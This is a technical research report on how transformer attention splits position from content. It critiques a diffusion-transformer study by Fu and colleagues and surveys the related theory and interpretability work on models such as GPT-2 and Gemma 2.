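Each of the four terms in a score depends on the sizes of the vectors as well as on the weights. If the content vectors were four times as long as the time embeddings, weights in the content-with-content block would count sixteen times as much as equal weights in the time-with-time block. A difference of that order is plausible, because if the entries of A have variance 1, each data entry has a variance of about 8, whereas the coordinates of an ordinary sine-and-cosine embedding have a mean square of one half. The learned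 map from 8 to 16 numbers may well even this out, but a heat map of the query-key product doesn't include that map.

DiT also rescales the tokens before attention. According to *Diffusion Vision Transformers for Image Generation* (2024), DiT takes in the diffusion step by applying a scale and a shift to each coordinate, both predicted by an extra component of the network. Fu and colleagues describe changes to how data enter DiT, so their networks presumably kept this mechanism. The scaling in effect multiplies the query-key product on both sides by factors that vary with the noise level. If the factors at some diffusion step were 3 for the content coordinates and 1 for the time coordinates, content weights would count nine times as much at that step, but the heat map of the raw weights would be the same at every step.

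It is also unclear what the coordinates hold in deeper layers. Fu and colleagues describe the input to a block as the 16 content numbers from the first linear map joined to the time embedding. That is exact only for the first block, since every block adds its output to the running vector. Their architecture diagram shows the time embedding entering only at the start, and they don't mention supplying it again later. If the value matrices mostly change the first 16 coordinates, attention leaves the embedding fairly intact, but the feed-forward layers can change any coordinate. By the fifth block, which the main plot shows, the last 16 coordinates may hold some content along with time. This would be easy to check by trying to predict the data from those coordinates in each layer.

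The claim about the value matrices goes even further beyond the evidence. The heat maps show that the large weights are on the content coordinates. Fu and colleagues conclude that the value matrix determines Σ, but they report no comparison between the two, which they would need to rule out a matrix that merely copies content. A proper comparison would have to include the learned map from 8 to 16 numbers and the output matrix that ordinarily follows V. Since Σ was random, one could train a second network on a different Σ and see whether the value matrices changed to match.

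### Averaging can make content matching look like Γ

The score maps come from running the network, so they already include the effects of vector length and rescaling. However, Fu and colleagues averaged them over 100,000 sequences, and the average of a content match is itself a picture of Γ. The argument that follows is original to this report.

Take the first layer, and write xᵢ for the noisy data at time i and eᵢ for the time embedding. The learned linear map can be folded into the weights. The score is then

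scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ + xᵢᵀ B eⱼ + eᵢᵀ B′ xⱼ + eᵢᵀ T eⱼ

where M, B, B′ and T come from the four blocks. Now average over many sequences. The data have mean zero and the time embeddings are the same in every sequence, so the two mixed terms average to zero. The last term doesn't change, because it contains no data.

The first term needs the covariance of the noisy data. The noise at different time steps is independent, so for i and j that differ, the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ is αₜ²ΓᵢⱼΣ. The average of xᵢᵀ M xⱼ is therefore

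αₜ² Γᵢⱼ tr(MΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For i = j the noise adds σₜ² tr(M), and the average is αₜ² tr(MΣ) + σₜ² tr(M).

For any M, the off-diagonal part of the averaged content match is a constant times Γ. The constant could be zero or negative, but it is positive for a head that attends more to tokens similar to the query token. Even if such a head made no use of dates, it would attend more to neighbouring days than to distant ones, because neighbouring days tend to have similar data.

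The three days and two stations of the previous section make this concrete. There Γ was 0.5 for neighbouring days and 0.25 for days two apart, and Σ had rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Let M be the identity matrix, so that the score is just the inner product of the two days' data, and set every weight that touches a time embedding to zero. The average scores are:

| Signal share αₜ² | Same day | Neighbouring days | Two days apart | Neighbouring ÷ same day |
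|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.90 | 1.35 | 0.675 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Under heavy noise, the map shows little more than a bright diagonal. As the noise falls, bands appear beside the diagonal, and in clean data the map is exactly 3Γ. This happens even though the example has no time embedding. Fu and colleagues saw the same progression in their score maps and took it as a sign that the layers capture temporal dependence through their time embeddings.

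If anything, the progression is harder to explain by matching on time. In the first layer, the term eᵢᵀTeⱼ contains neither the data nor the noise level, so on its own it would give the same map at every diffusion step. DiT's scale and shift factors might account for the change, because they depend on the diffusion step and could strengthen the time coordinates as the noise falls. In deeper layers, earlier blocks could also have altered those coordinates. The maps are consistent with both explanations.

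The problem remains in deeper layers, though the formula is more complicated because their content is no longer the raw data. If that content is still roughly a linear function of the data, its average match still reflects how strongly it correlates over time. Attention in earlier layers may have smoothed that correlation.

The heat maps of the weights count against pure content matching. If heads found their positions by comparing data, the content-with-content block should be prominent, but it is pale beside the time-with-time block. This is the best reason to think that the trained heads use time embeddings. The heat maps don't show how much of the score comes from content and how much from time, because of the unknown vector lengths and the rescaling. They also don't show how much each contributes to the likeness to Γ, since a small content term could add a Γ-shaped band to a time-with-time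 term of some other shape.

Two further measurements would help a lot, and both need only the trained network. The first is to pass the 128 time embeddings through T without the data and plot the result. For the first layer, with the rescaling included, this gives the exact contribution of time. The second is to measure how much the score maps vary between sequences. A head that matches only on time has nearly the same map for every sequence. In the content-matching example with clean data, the score for neighbouring days has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 3, so individual maps would look quite different from their average.

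### A score that equals Γ would give the wrong pattern

Even if the time embeddings produce the maps, it matters that Fu and colleagues compared Γ with the scores rather than with the attention pattern. DiT's softmax exponentiates the scores, so a head that weights other time steps in proportion to Γ needs scores that follow the logarithm of Γ, which for this kernel is −h²/128 at a gap of h steps.

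A calculation for the kernel in the U-Net comparison shows that the difference is large. The last two columns give the attention weight at each gap, relative to the weight at gap zero, for scores equal to Γ and 5Γ.

| Gap | Γ | Score that softmax needs | Weight if score = Γ | Weight if score = 5Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.46 | −0.8 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.044 | −3.1 | 0.38 | 0.008 |
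| 40 | 0.000004 | −12.5 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

If a head's scores equal Γ, it gives a time step 40 away more than a third of the weight it gives the current one, although the two are practically uncorrelated. Multiplying the scores by 5 makes the weight at a gap of 10 far too small, and the weights of distant steps still level off above zero. No multiple of Γ can match its logarithm, because Γ levels off at zero while the logarithm keeps falling.

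These cases are hard to tell apart by eye, because Γ and its logarithm both peak on the diagonal and fall away from it. A close numerical match between the averaged scores and Γ would be evidence for content matching over the softmax construction, because content matching predicts a multiple of Γ away from the diagonal and the softmax construction predicts the logarithm of Γ. A plot of the patterns after softmax would be more informative about what the heads read.

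A trained network may not need a pattern equal to Γ. The gradient-descent construction requires that pattern, but the depth results suggest that the network does not follow that construction. Other linear maps that help compute the score also give nearby time steps more weight than distant ones, and their patterns need not equal Γ.

### A bouncing ball

The version of Fu and colleagues' work published at the ICLR conference in 2025 includes a test on non-Gaussian data. They simulated videos of a ball that sets off in a random direction inside a box and bounces off the walls, using greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it) on 20,000 frames to reduce each frame to two numbers. They then trained a diffusion transformer on the compressed versions of 10,000 240-frame videos.

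The generated videos looked right, with smooth motion and proper bounces, and the covariance between frames in 1,000 generated samples resembled the true covariance. In the first transformer block's query-key product, the time-with-time submatrix again dominated.

This is useful evidence that the preference for time doesn't depend on Gaussian data. When a ball changes direction abruptly, the best way to combine frames can depend on where the ball is, so content could have played a larger role in determining which frames the model attends to. But at least the first block relied mainly on position in the sequence, as far as we can tell from its weights. The first block also has the clearest token contents, although in the Gaussian experiments the first layer's scores were among those that did not resemble Γ.

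The test provides almost no evidence about the spatial half of the claim. Fu and colleagues show a query-key product here but no value matrix, and the data have little spatial dependence. If the two compressed numbers track the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the symmetry of the box makes them uncorrelated with equal variances, so Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. A value matrix that represented Σ would then be indistinguishable from one that just copied the data.

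The same symmetry makes the covariance separable, since both coordinates follow the same temporal pattern. The ball data therefore violate the Gaussian assumption but remain nearly separable. Data whose entries change at different speeds would have been a harder test of whether one query-key product per layer can represent the temporal dependence.

### Spatial dependence appears first in training

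Fu and colleagues also followed the generated data through training, on 10,000 sequences. Between steps 40 and 56, the fitted multiple of Σ developed as follows:

| Epochs of training | Fitted multiple of Σ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

After one epoch, the network made steps 16 apart covary about nine times too strongly. (This measure compares the generated covariance with the true variance at a single step, so it can exceed 1, unlike a correlation.) The relations among the 8 entries were roughly right within the first few epochs, but the temporal pattern didn't settle until after epoch 50. The network learned strong temporal correlations before weak ones.

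The value matrices may learn Σ before the query-key products learn Γ, which would fit the proposed division of labour. The curve cannot confirm this because it tracks the covariance of the samples, not the weights, and the samples could match Σ before Γ for other reasons. All pairs of time steps share the same Σ, up to a factor, so a network can get the spatial pattern right everywhere before it can tell near steps from distant ones. Weak correlations between distant steps probably also contribute little to the training loss, which would slow their learning in whatever matrix holds them. Heat maps from networks saved at epochs 1, 10 and 50 would provide a direct test. If the value matrices do learn first, they should be close to their final form while the time-with-time blocks are still changing.

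## When training leads attention to position and when to content

Fu and colleagues' heat maps come from one architecture trained on one family of data. Other researchers have simplified the transformer enough to prove which weights gradient descent reaches, or which weights minimize the training loss. In their results, queries and keys tend to depend on position when the useful token has the same position in every training sequence, and on content when its position varies enough. The amount of data can also matter. Most of the proofs assume part of the separation, so they provide less support than they first seem to for the claim that query-key and value matrices separate time from content.

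### How training changes a score

Differentiating the formula for a head shows what pushes queries and keys one way or the other. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to what the head adds to token i. Reading from token j then helps by the amount bᵢⱼ = −gᵢ·V yⱼ, and gradient descent pushes scoreᵢⱼ in proportion to

aᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − sum over k of aᵢₖ bᵢₖ).

Training pushes up the score between tokens i and j if token j helps more than the average of what the head currently attends to. The query-key product changes by the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of this push times yᵢyⱼᵀ.

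Each token's vector joins content to a time embedding, so this sum splits into the same four blocks as the score. The time-with-time block grows when the same pairs of positions help across many sequences. If the helpful positions keep changing, their contributions spread over many entries of that block. The content-with-content block can then grow faster, as long as the helpful pairs share some content.

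The value matrix has to learn something first. If V is zero, or gives every token the same output, no token helps more than the average and the query-key product doesn't move. (This may be one reason why the samples of Fu and colleagues matched Σ before Γ.)

### One layer: positions in the scores, content in the values

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) gave an early proof of this kind for images. Each token is a patch of the image, and its position in the image serves as the time index. The patches belong to hidden groups, which are the same for every image. In each image, all patches of one group carry a fixed vector multiplied by the image's label, +1 or −1. The other patches carry that vector with a random sign or not at all. A network can't find the label by summing all the patches, because the random patches outnumber the informative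 ones, but it can if each patch attends to its own group.

The simplified network has one layer, with one trainable score for each pair of positions and a single trainable value vector applied to the patches. Gradient descent first aligns the value vector with the signal, until the random patches limit progress. The scores within groups then start to grow faster than those between groups, because patches in the informative group agree with the label while patches elsewhere agree only by chance. This reduces the noise from the random patches, and the value vector grows again. At the end of training, each position's highest scores are exactly those for its own group.

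Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a transformer could solve this task without position vectors that reflect the groups, so the task alone doesn't force a network to learn such vectors. When they switched to independent Gaussian patches and a different labelling rule, a one-layer network reached a low test error even though its position vectors showed no trace of the rule's structure. A network can therefore perform well without its weights reflecting the structure of the task.

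An experiment on real images compared ordinary attention with attention whose scores used only positions. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, the position-only network reached 68.9% accuracy and the ordinary one reached 71.9%, so including content in the queries and keys added three percentage points.

A more recent theorem, from Shi and Cao (2025), is the closest to the proposal of Fu and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* considers a walker on a circle of K nodes who steps clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. A one-layer transformer has to predict the next node from the history. Each past token is represented by a one-hot vector for the node (a 1 in that node's slot and 0 elsewhere) joined to a position vector. Gradient descent trains the query-key product and the value matrix together, starting both at zero.

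At first the head averages the whole history. That average is slightly informative about the next node, so the value matrix begins to link neighbouring nodes. The most recent token then becomes more useful than the others, so attention shifts towards it, and the cleaner input improves the value matrix. For p strictly between 0 and 1 and a long enough history, Shi and Cao proved that nearly all the attention ends up on the most recent token and that the value matrix converges, up to scale, to the walk's table of transition probabilities.

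So queries and keys handle position and the value matrix handles content, which supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim fails because the value matrix holds a temporal relation. With six nodes and p = 1/2, the value matrix approaches a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 for each neighbour, whereas Σ, the covariance of the one-hot vector at a single time, has 5/36 on the diagonal and −1/36 everywhere else. The forecasting example in the section on constructed networks had the same outcome.

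When p is 1, the walk is perfectly predictable, but training fails. In the experiments, the history had 96 steps on six nodes, so the walker visited every node exactly 16 times and the average over the history contained no information about the next node. The value matrix did not learn to distinguish the nodes, attention stayed uniform, and accuracy stayed near 1/6. With small random starting weights, the network still fell short of full accuracy after 1,000 iterations, although it had learned the p = 1/2 walk after about 400. Gradient descent may therefore not find a simple positional rule quickly, even when one exists.

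### Position in the first layer, content in the second

With two layers, training can produce a different kind of separation. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generated sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position is the same in all sequences, but each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition probabilities. To predict what follows the last token, the network must find earlier tokens whose parent was the same symbol and see what those tokens were. (When the parent is always the preceding token, this is an induction head, which the next section takes up.)

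To see what each weight does, they used a disentangled transformer, a model design from earlier interpretability work. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream as new coordinates instead of adding it to the existing ones, so a weight's row and column show which layer's output it reads. With 10 symbols and 20 positions, as in one of their experiments, each token's vector starts with 30 numbers and has 60 after one single-head layer and 120 after two. Every attention-only transformer has an equivalent of this form.

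In the trained networks, only one block of each matrix became large:

- In the first layer, it was the position-with-position block, which converged to a table of each token's parent. Each token therefore copies its parent.
- In the second layer, it was a token-with-token block, close to the identity matrix, which compares the last token with the parents that the first layer copied.
- In the output matrix, which also does the work of the value matrices, it was a block that copies the selected tokens unchanged.

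The values handle content in both layers, but the query-key product handles position only in the first layer. This separation across depth contradicts the third part of the claim stated in the first section, that the same split recurs in layer after layer.

The first layer finds the parents because its gradient increases the attention score between a token and its parent more than the token's score with any other earlier position. The increase for the parent is proportional to the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero for independent variables. Nichani and colleagues proved that the increase is smaller for the other positions, using the fact that information can only be lost along a chain of dependence.

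For example, suppose sequences are built from two symbols and each token's parent is the token before it. In half of the sequences a token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, and in the other half it differs from its parent with probability 0.9. Their formula then gives a push of 0.64 for the preceding token, 0 for the token two back and 0.41 for the token three back. The push for the token two back is zero because the two kinds of sequence push in opposite directions and cancel. No fixed rule about which symbol follows which works for both kinds, but the parent is always in the same position.

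*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) in effect swaps what stays fixed and what varies. All its sequences share one table of transition probabilities. Each token depends on a single earlier token at a random lag, and each sequence has its own lag probabilities, so the network has to infer from the sequence which lags matter.

The disentangled transformer constructed for this task has three layers. The first layer's query-key weights hold the logarithms of the transition probabilities, plus a bonus that restricts attention to the permitted lags. If the preceding token leads to the current symbol with probability 0.6, and the token two back does so with probability 0.2, softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights estimate how likely each lag is to have produced the current symbol. The value matrix attaches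 a lag label to whatever the head reads, so the head's output has 0.75 in the slot for lag 1 and 0.25 in the slot for lag 2. The layer also copies the tokens, but the later layers don't use those copies. The second layer averages the lag weights over the sequence, and the third uses the averages to set how much it reads from each lag.

In the first layer, this solution nearly reverses Fu and colleagues' proposal, since the query-key product holds a relation between contents and the value side carries time. D'Angelo and Flammarion do not prove that gradient descent must find this solution, but when they trained three-layer networks from scratch, both disentangled and standard transformers learned attention patterns that closely matched it. The first-layer matrix of a trained disentangled network also matched the true transition table after softmax.

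### How much data, and how varied

A single layer can also shift from attending by position to attending by content on the same task as its training set grows. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analyzed such a case in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. The inputs are pairs of Gaussian tokens, and the correct output mixes them partly by a fixed table of positional weights and partly by softmax attention on content. The network trained on this task uses one trainable vector for both queries and keys, and its value matrix is the identity.

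For tokens with many entries, they derived equations for the minima of the training loss and found two that mattered. In one, the trained vector aligns with the position vectors and not with the direction that determines the content-based attention. In the other, it aligns with that direction and not with the position vectors. The positional minimum is lower when the number of training examples per token entry is below a threshold, and the content-based minimum is lower above it. The threshold is higher for tasks that depend more on position. This makes sense because the network is given the position vectors but has to estimate the content direction, which has as many unknowns as a token has entries.

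The result shows which minimum is lowest, but training may not reach it. To confirm the theory with gradient descent, Cui and colleagues started from weights close to each minimum. Starting near the content-based minimum requires knowing the answer in advance. From random starting weights, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in another.

The sharp switch also depends on how the task combines position and content. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) includes a variant in which position enters inside the target's softmax, and there the best weights move smoothly from content to position as the task becomes more positional. But abrupt changes do occur in ordinary training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues studied how one layer learns to copy and found that the structured attention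 pattern appears in a jump as the amount of training data grows. They confirmed the jump with Adam, a standard training algorithm. When they replaced softmax with linear attention, the change began continuously.

The variety of training data can matter as much as its quantity. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences with ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, an answer, ℓ more filler tokens and the trigger again. To produce the answer next, the network can look for the token that followed the earlier trigger, or it can rely on the answer always being in the middle of the sequence. Both methods work perfectly on the training data, but only the first still works when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

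After one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the query-key product, the query-key product contains both methods as separate terms. Each length ℓ adds strength to its own positional link, from the final position to the middle one, but all lengths strengthen the same content link between triggers. The balance depends on the quantity

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths),

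where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. Kawata and colleagues proved that the network learns the content rule when R is below a threshold and relies on position when R is above another, with both thresholds inversely proportional to the number of different triggers. More triggers favour position, since the content signal is divided among them.

R is 1 if every sequence has ℓ = 3, 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be any value from 3 to 8, and 0.20 for lengths from 10 to 15. In the experiment with two triggers, training on the first set produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5, and the content link dominated after training on the second. A three-layer transformer with all its weights trained together showed the same trend, but the transition was more gradual.

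*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) follows individual heads through training on two tasks. The heads begin with nearly uniform attention, and some become purely positional or purely symbolic (content-based) as the network learns the task.

By this reasoning, training on Fu and colleagues' data should lead attention to position, because the useful steps are at the same lags in every sequence. But training should also strengthen the content-with-content block somewhat, since nearby steps have similar data. None of these theorems covers denoising correlated Gaussian data, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

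### Which parts of the split the proofs assume

The proofs differ in how much freedom they leave to training:

| Study | What the scores can use | Value side | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Position only | Reads content only; trained | Joint |
| Nichani and colleagues | Position in layer 1, tokens in layer 2 | Fixed copying | Layer 1, then layer 2 |
| Cui and colleagues | Both | Fixed at the identity | None; minima of the loss |
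| Kawata and colleagues | Both | Reads both; trained | One step on values, then one on query-key |
| Shi and Cao | Position for the query, both for the tokens read | Reads content only; trained | Joint |

Only two of these proofs let the attention scores use position and content freely, and in both the outcome depends on the data. The value matrix has access to positions in only one of the five. Shi and Cao come closest to deriving the split. They prove that attention picks the right position and that the values learn the right relation. But their query token has no content, so it cannot be matched to other tokens by content, and their value matrix never receives a position vector.

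*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes an even more restricted case of positional attention, in which scores depend only on position vectors and the value matrix stays fixed while the query-key product takes a gradient step. That step moves attention to the last of three tokens. Since content can't affect the scores, this result can't show whether training favors position over content, only which position it favors.

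Staged training also builds in some of the result. In the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, the second layer's query-key matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity, so it matches equal tokens before the first layer has learned anything. The first layer's gradient is proportional to that multiple, so it would vanish if the matrix started at zero. Their experiments are stronger evidence on this point than the theorem, because the blocks that the proof sets to zero were free to grow in the experiments but stayed small.

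All five studies also simplify the queries and keys, either by tying them together or by training their product as a single matrix, and this changes the path of training. When the query matrix Q and the key matrix K are separate, each one's gradient is proportional to the other, so if both start at zero, neither changes. Shi and Cao can start from zero only because they merge the two.

With one-hot position vectors, the query-key product has a separate entry for every pair of positions, so it can store any table of parents. Fu and colleagues use time embeddings with only 16 dimensions for 128 steps. The time-with-time scores in their first layer therefore form a matrix of rank at most 16, and learning about one pair of steps also changes the scores of others.

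## Position and content in the attention of trained language models

The results on training suggest that the proposed split will be less clear in language models. Attention came to depend on content when the position of the useful token varied between sequences, and in text that position varies constantly. For example, the earlier mention of a name may be three words back or three hundred. Trained language models contain many heads that attend mainly by position, especially in early layers. They also contain heads that match words with words, and the induction head, one of their best-understood mechanisms, depends on both position and content.

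With text, one can directly test only the weaker claim that queries and keys handle position and values handle content. The Gaussian sequences of Fu and colleagues had a fixed covariance matrix Σ that one could look for in the value matrix. A language model learns its own word vectors, so no such covariance matrix exists before training.

### The four terms of an attention score

Older language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, add a position vector pᵢ to the vector xᵢ of each word. The first layer therefore receives yᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ. With M for the query-key product QᵀK, the score again splits into four terms:

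scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ + xᵢᵀ M pⱼ + pᵢᵀ M xⱼ + pᵢᵀ M pⱼ.

*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a language model with separate vectors for content and position, calls these terms content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position. The first half of each name refers to token i, which reads, and the second half to token j, from which it reads. The two mixed terms connect words with places. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "river flooded bank", which these terms allow a model to score as more plausible than "bank flooded river". (Some redesigned models do without them, such as TUPE, which *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes.)

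Fu and colleagues joined content and time end to end, so each term had its own block of M. In GPT-2 the whole of M acts on both. The terms still separate cleanly if content vectors and position vectors are perpendicular, as in the following example. Each vector has two numbers, the first for content and the second for position. The word "cold" has content 1, "red" has 2 and "wine" has 1, and positions count from 1. Let M have rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). When "wine" stands third, its vector is (1, 3), and its scores for the two words before it are:

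| Phrase | Word read | Content-to-content | Content-to-position | Position-to-content | Position-to-position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold red wine | cold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| cold red wine | red | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| red cold wine | red | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| red cold wine | cold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When the adjectives change places, the content-to-content and position-to-content terms move with the words, and the other two stay with the positions. For a fixed reading token, the score is therefore the sum of a part that depends on the position read and a part that depends on the word read. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns this sum into a product. In "cold red wine", the positional parts are 1.1 and 2.2, which on their own would give weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying these by exp(0.8) for "cold" and exp(1.6)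 for "red", then rescaling, gives the actual weights of 0.13 and 0.87. All these weights leave out the attention of "wine" to itself.

### Positional kernels in GPT-2

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) applied this factorization to the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The positional factor, which Gibson calls the positional kernel, is the attention pattern a head would have if every token it could attend to were the same word.

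The factorization isn't exact, because GPT-2 rescales each token's vector before attention by a length that depends on both the word and its position. Gibson replaced that length with estimates that allow the key to be split into two parts. This works because word and position vectors in GPT-2 Small are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.15. Gibson compared the approximate attention patterns with the true ones on 100 random web texts. For the six heads Gibson analyzed closely, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

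The kernels come in three shapes. Some heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, some attend about equally to the whole text, and some attend widely, with attention fading slowly over distance. The kernels depend mainly on the distance between two tokens and only weakly on the current word, so the content-to-position term has little influence in this layer. The attended words have some influence, since three of the six slowly fading heads emphasize stop words (very common words such as "the") to varying degrees.

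Gibson also examined what the six slowly fading heads contribute to neurons in the feed-forward part of the layer. The formula applies the value-output product to each word as if it stood at the current position, so the values can differ only by word. It also gives all six heads the same kernel. Even so, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions over 1,000 texts and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. One neuron found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, based on words such as "colour" and "color".

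These heads come close to what Fu and colleagues described. Position largely determines the attention weights, and the values carry words, so the output is a summary of the recent vocabulary. The evidence about the values is somewhat one-sided, because Gibson selected neurons that respond strongly to particular words and would have missed a neuron that used positions carried by the values. The first layer is also the easiest to interpret, as it was in the networks of Fu and colleagues.

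### Rotary embeddings leave no position block

Most current language models don't add position vectors. They use rotary embeddings, which group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treat each pair as an arrow in a plane. The arrow turns by a fixed angle for every step along the sequence. When two tokens are compared, only the difference between their turns matters, so the score is

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ Qᵀ R K xⱼ

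where x is the token's vector in the residual stream and the rotation R depends only on the distance between i and j.

Here position is no longer one vector in a sum. If a query arrow and a key arrow have lengths a and b and start at an angle φ to each other, their contribution to the score is ab cos(φ + θm) at a distance of m tokens, where θ is the angle per step. Content sets a, b and φ, and distance shifts the angle. For arrows of length 1 that start in the same direction, the contributions are:

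| Distance in tokens | Fast pair (θ = 1 radian) | Slow pair (θ = 0.01 radian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The slow pair turns very little over the length of a sentence, so it can match content there. The fast pair turns noticeably with every token. With the usual range of angles, the fastest pair in a 128-dimensional head makes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

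If the key arrow points the opposite way, every sign in the table reverses. So in the fast pair, a word that raises the score at a distance of 1 can lower it at a distance of 3. Gibson warns that a rotary head could score one word above another at even positions and below it at odd ones. No single kernel would describe such a head. After a preliminary look at the Pythia language models, Gibson couldn't rule out that something like this happens in them.

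The heat maps of Fu and colleagues have no direct equivalent in a rotary model because no columns of Q or K are reserved for position. Some algebra brings back a purely positional term, however. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation u, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation v. The score is then

q̄ᵀRk̄ + q̄ᵀRvⱼ + uᵢᵀRk̄ + uᵢᵀRvⱼ.

The first term depends only on distance, and the other three depend on both distance and content. A rotary head can therefore attend by position if its queries and keys have a large component that is nearly the same for every token. Finding that component requires running the model on text to compute the averages, because the weights alone don't determine them.

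### Heads that follow positions and heads that follow words

Swapping tokens, as in the "cold red wine" example, gives a test that works for any way of encoding position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a definition. When the tokens a head reads are shuffled, the head acts positionally on that input if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolically if each token keeps its score.

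The head in the example is neither positional nor symbolic. Swapping the adjectives changes the score at each position by 0.8 and the score of each word by 1.1, so the head is somewhat closer to positional. "Cold" in first place and "red" in second place differ in both word and place, so if neither change affected the score, their scores would be equal. Urrutia and colleagues generalize this by proving that the variance of the scores is at most the average squared change at fixed positions plus the average squared change for fixed words, with both averages taken over all shuffles. In the example, the variance is 0.90 and the bound is 0.32 + 0.61, or about 0.93. A head can therefore be both positional and symbolic only if it attends equally to everything.

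They also proved limits on what one layer with a single head can compute:

- If the last token is a number j and the task is to output the symbol at position j, a purely symbolic head fails and a purely positional one can succeed.
- If the task is to find an earlier pair that starts with the current symbol, a purely symbolic head can succeed. A purely positional one fails, provided the rest of the network is too simple to do the matching itself.
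- If the symbol has occurred more than once and the latest occurrence counts, neither kind is enough. A head with one pair of dimensions that doesn't rotate and another that rotates slowly can do it.

In the first task, the content of the last token determines which position to read. The head is positional under this definition because it ignores the content of the tokens it reads, but it relies on the content-to-position term. Fu and colleagues' claim is stricter because it requires the position-to-position term to dominate.

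Urrutia and colleagues scored the heads in a version of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, with about 2 billion parameters. They gave it a list of 256 names and favourite colours, followed by a question about one of the names. They divided the prompt into blocks, swapped pairs of blocks, and compared the average attention to each block before and after the swap. Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. They repeated the analysis on four other models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families.

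When each rotating pair of dimensions was scored separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. The method may have contributed to this result, because a sentence such as "Alice likes the color Red" is about as long as one turn of the fastest pair. Averaging over a block of that length would smooth out much of the pair's effect.

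The scores also depend on the prompt, not just on the weights. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first name in the list, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the name moved towards the end. The same query-key products can thus act by content on one prompt and by position on another. Position may also play a part even when the symbolic score is high. If each block contains a whole name-colour pair, swapping blocks leaves every colour next to its name, so anything an earlier layer has copied from a neighbouring token moves with the block.

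### One layer, several rules for where to read

The analysis so far has treated each head as a unit, but a head may combine several rules or share a single rule with other heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports both in a four-layer rotary model with 67 million parameters. The method decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. An optimizer adjusts the subcomponents so that few of them matter on any given input and removing any combination of the others changes the output as little as possible.

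The second attention layer has 15 query subcomponents, 48 key subcomponents and 226 value subcomponents in use. Three pairings of queries and keys show how differently one layer can choose where to read:

| Query subcomponent responds to | Key subcomponent responds to | Resulting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every token | Almost every token | The preceding token and other recent ones |
| Almost every token (the same subcomponent) | Punctuation, line breaks and some linking words | The last boundary between phrases, often further back |
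| Verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "It" | An earlier "it", as in "it is" |

The first pairing is a real example of the positional term in the algebra above. Its query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and its key piece on 99.8%, so what they share is nearly constant. Their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and several others do the same to a lesser degree.

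The second pairing combines position with content, and the third matches content with content, sometimes linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A heat map of the layer's whole query-key product would add all three. Even with the pieces separated, the weights alone don't determine whether a pair raises or lowers the score. The method also needs the average sign of each piece's activation on text.

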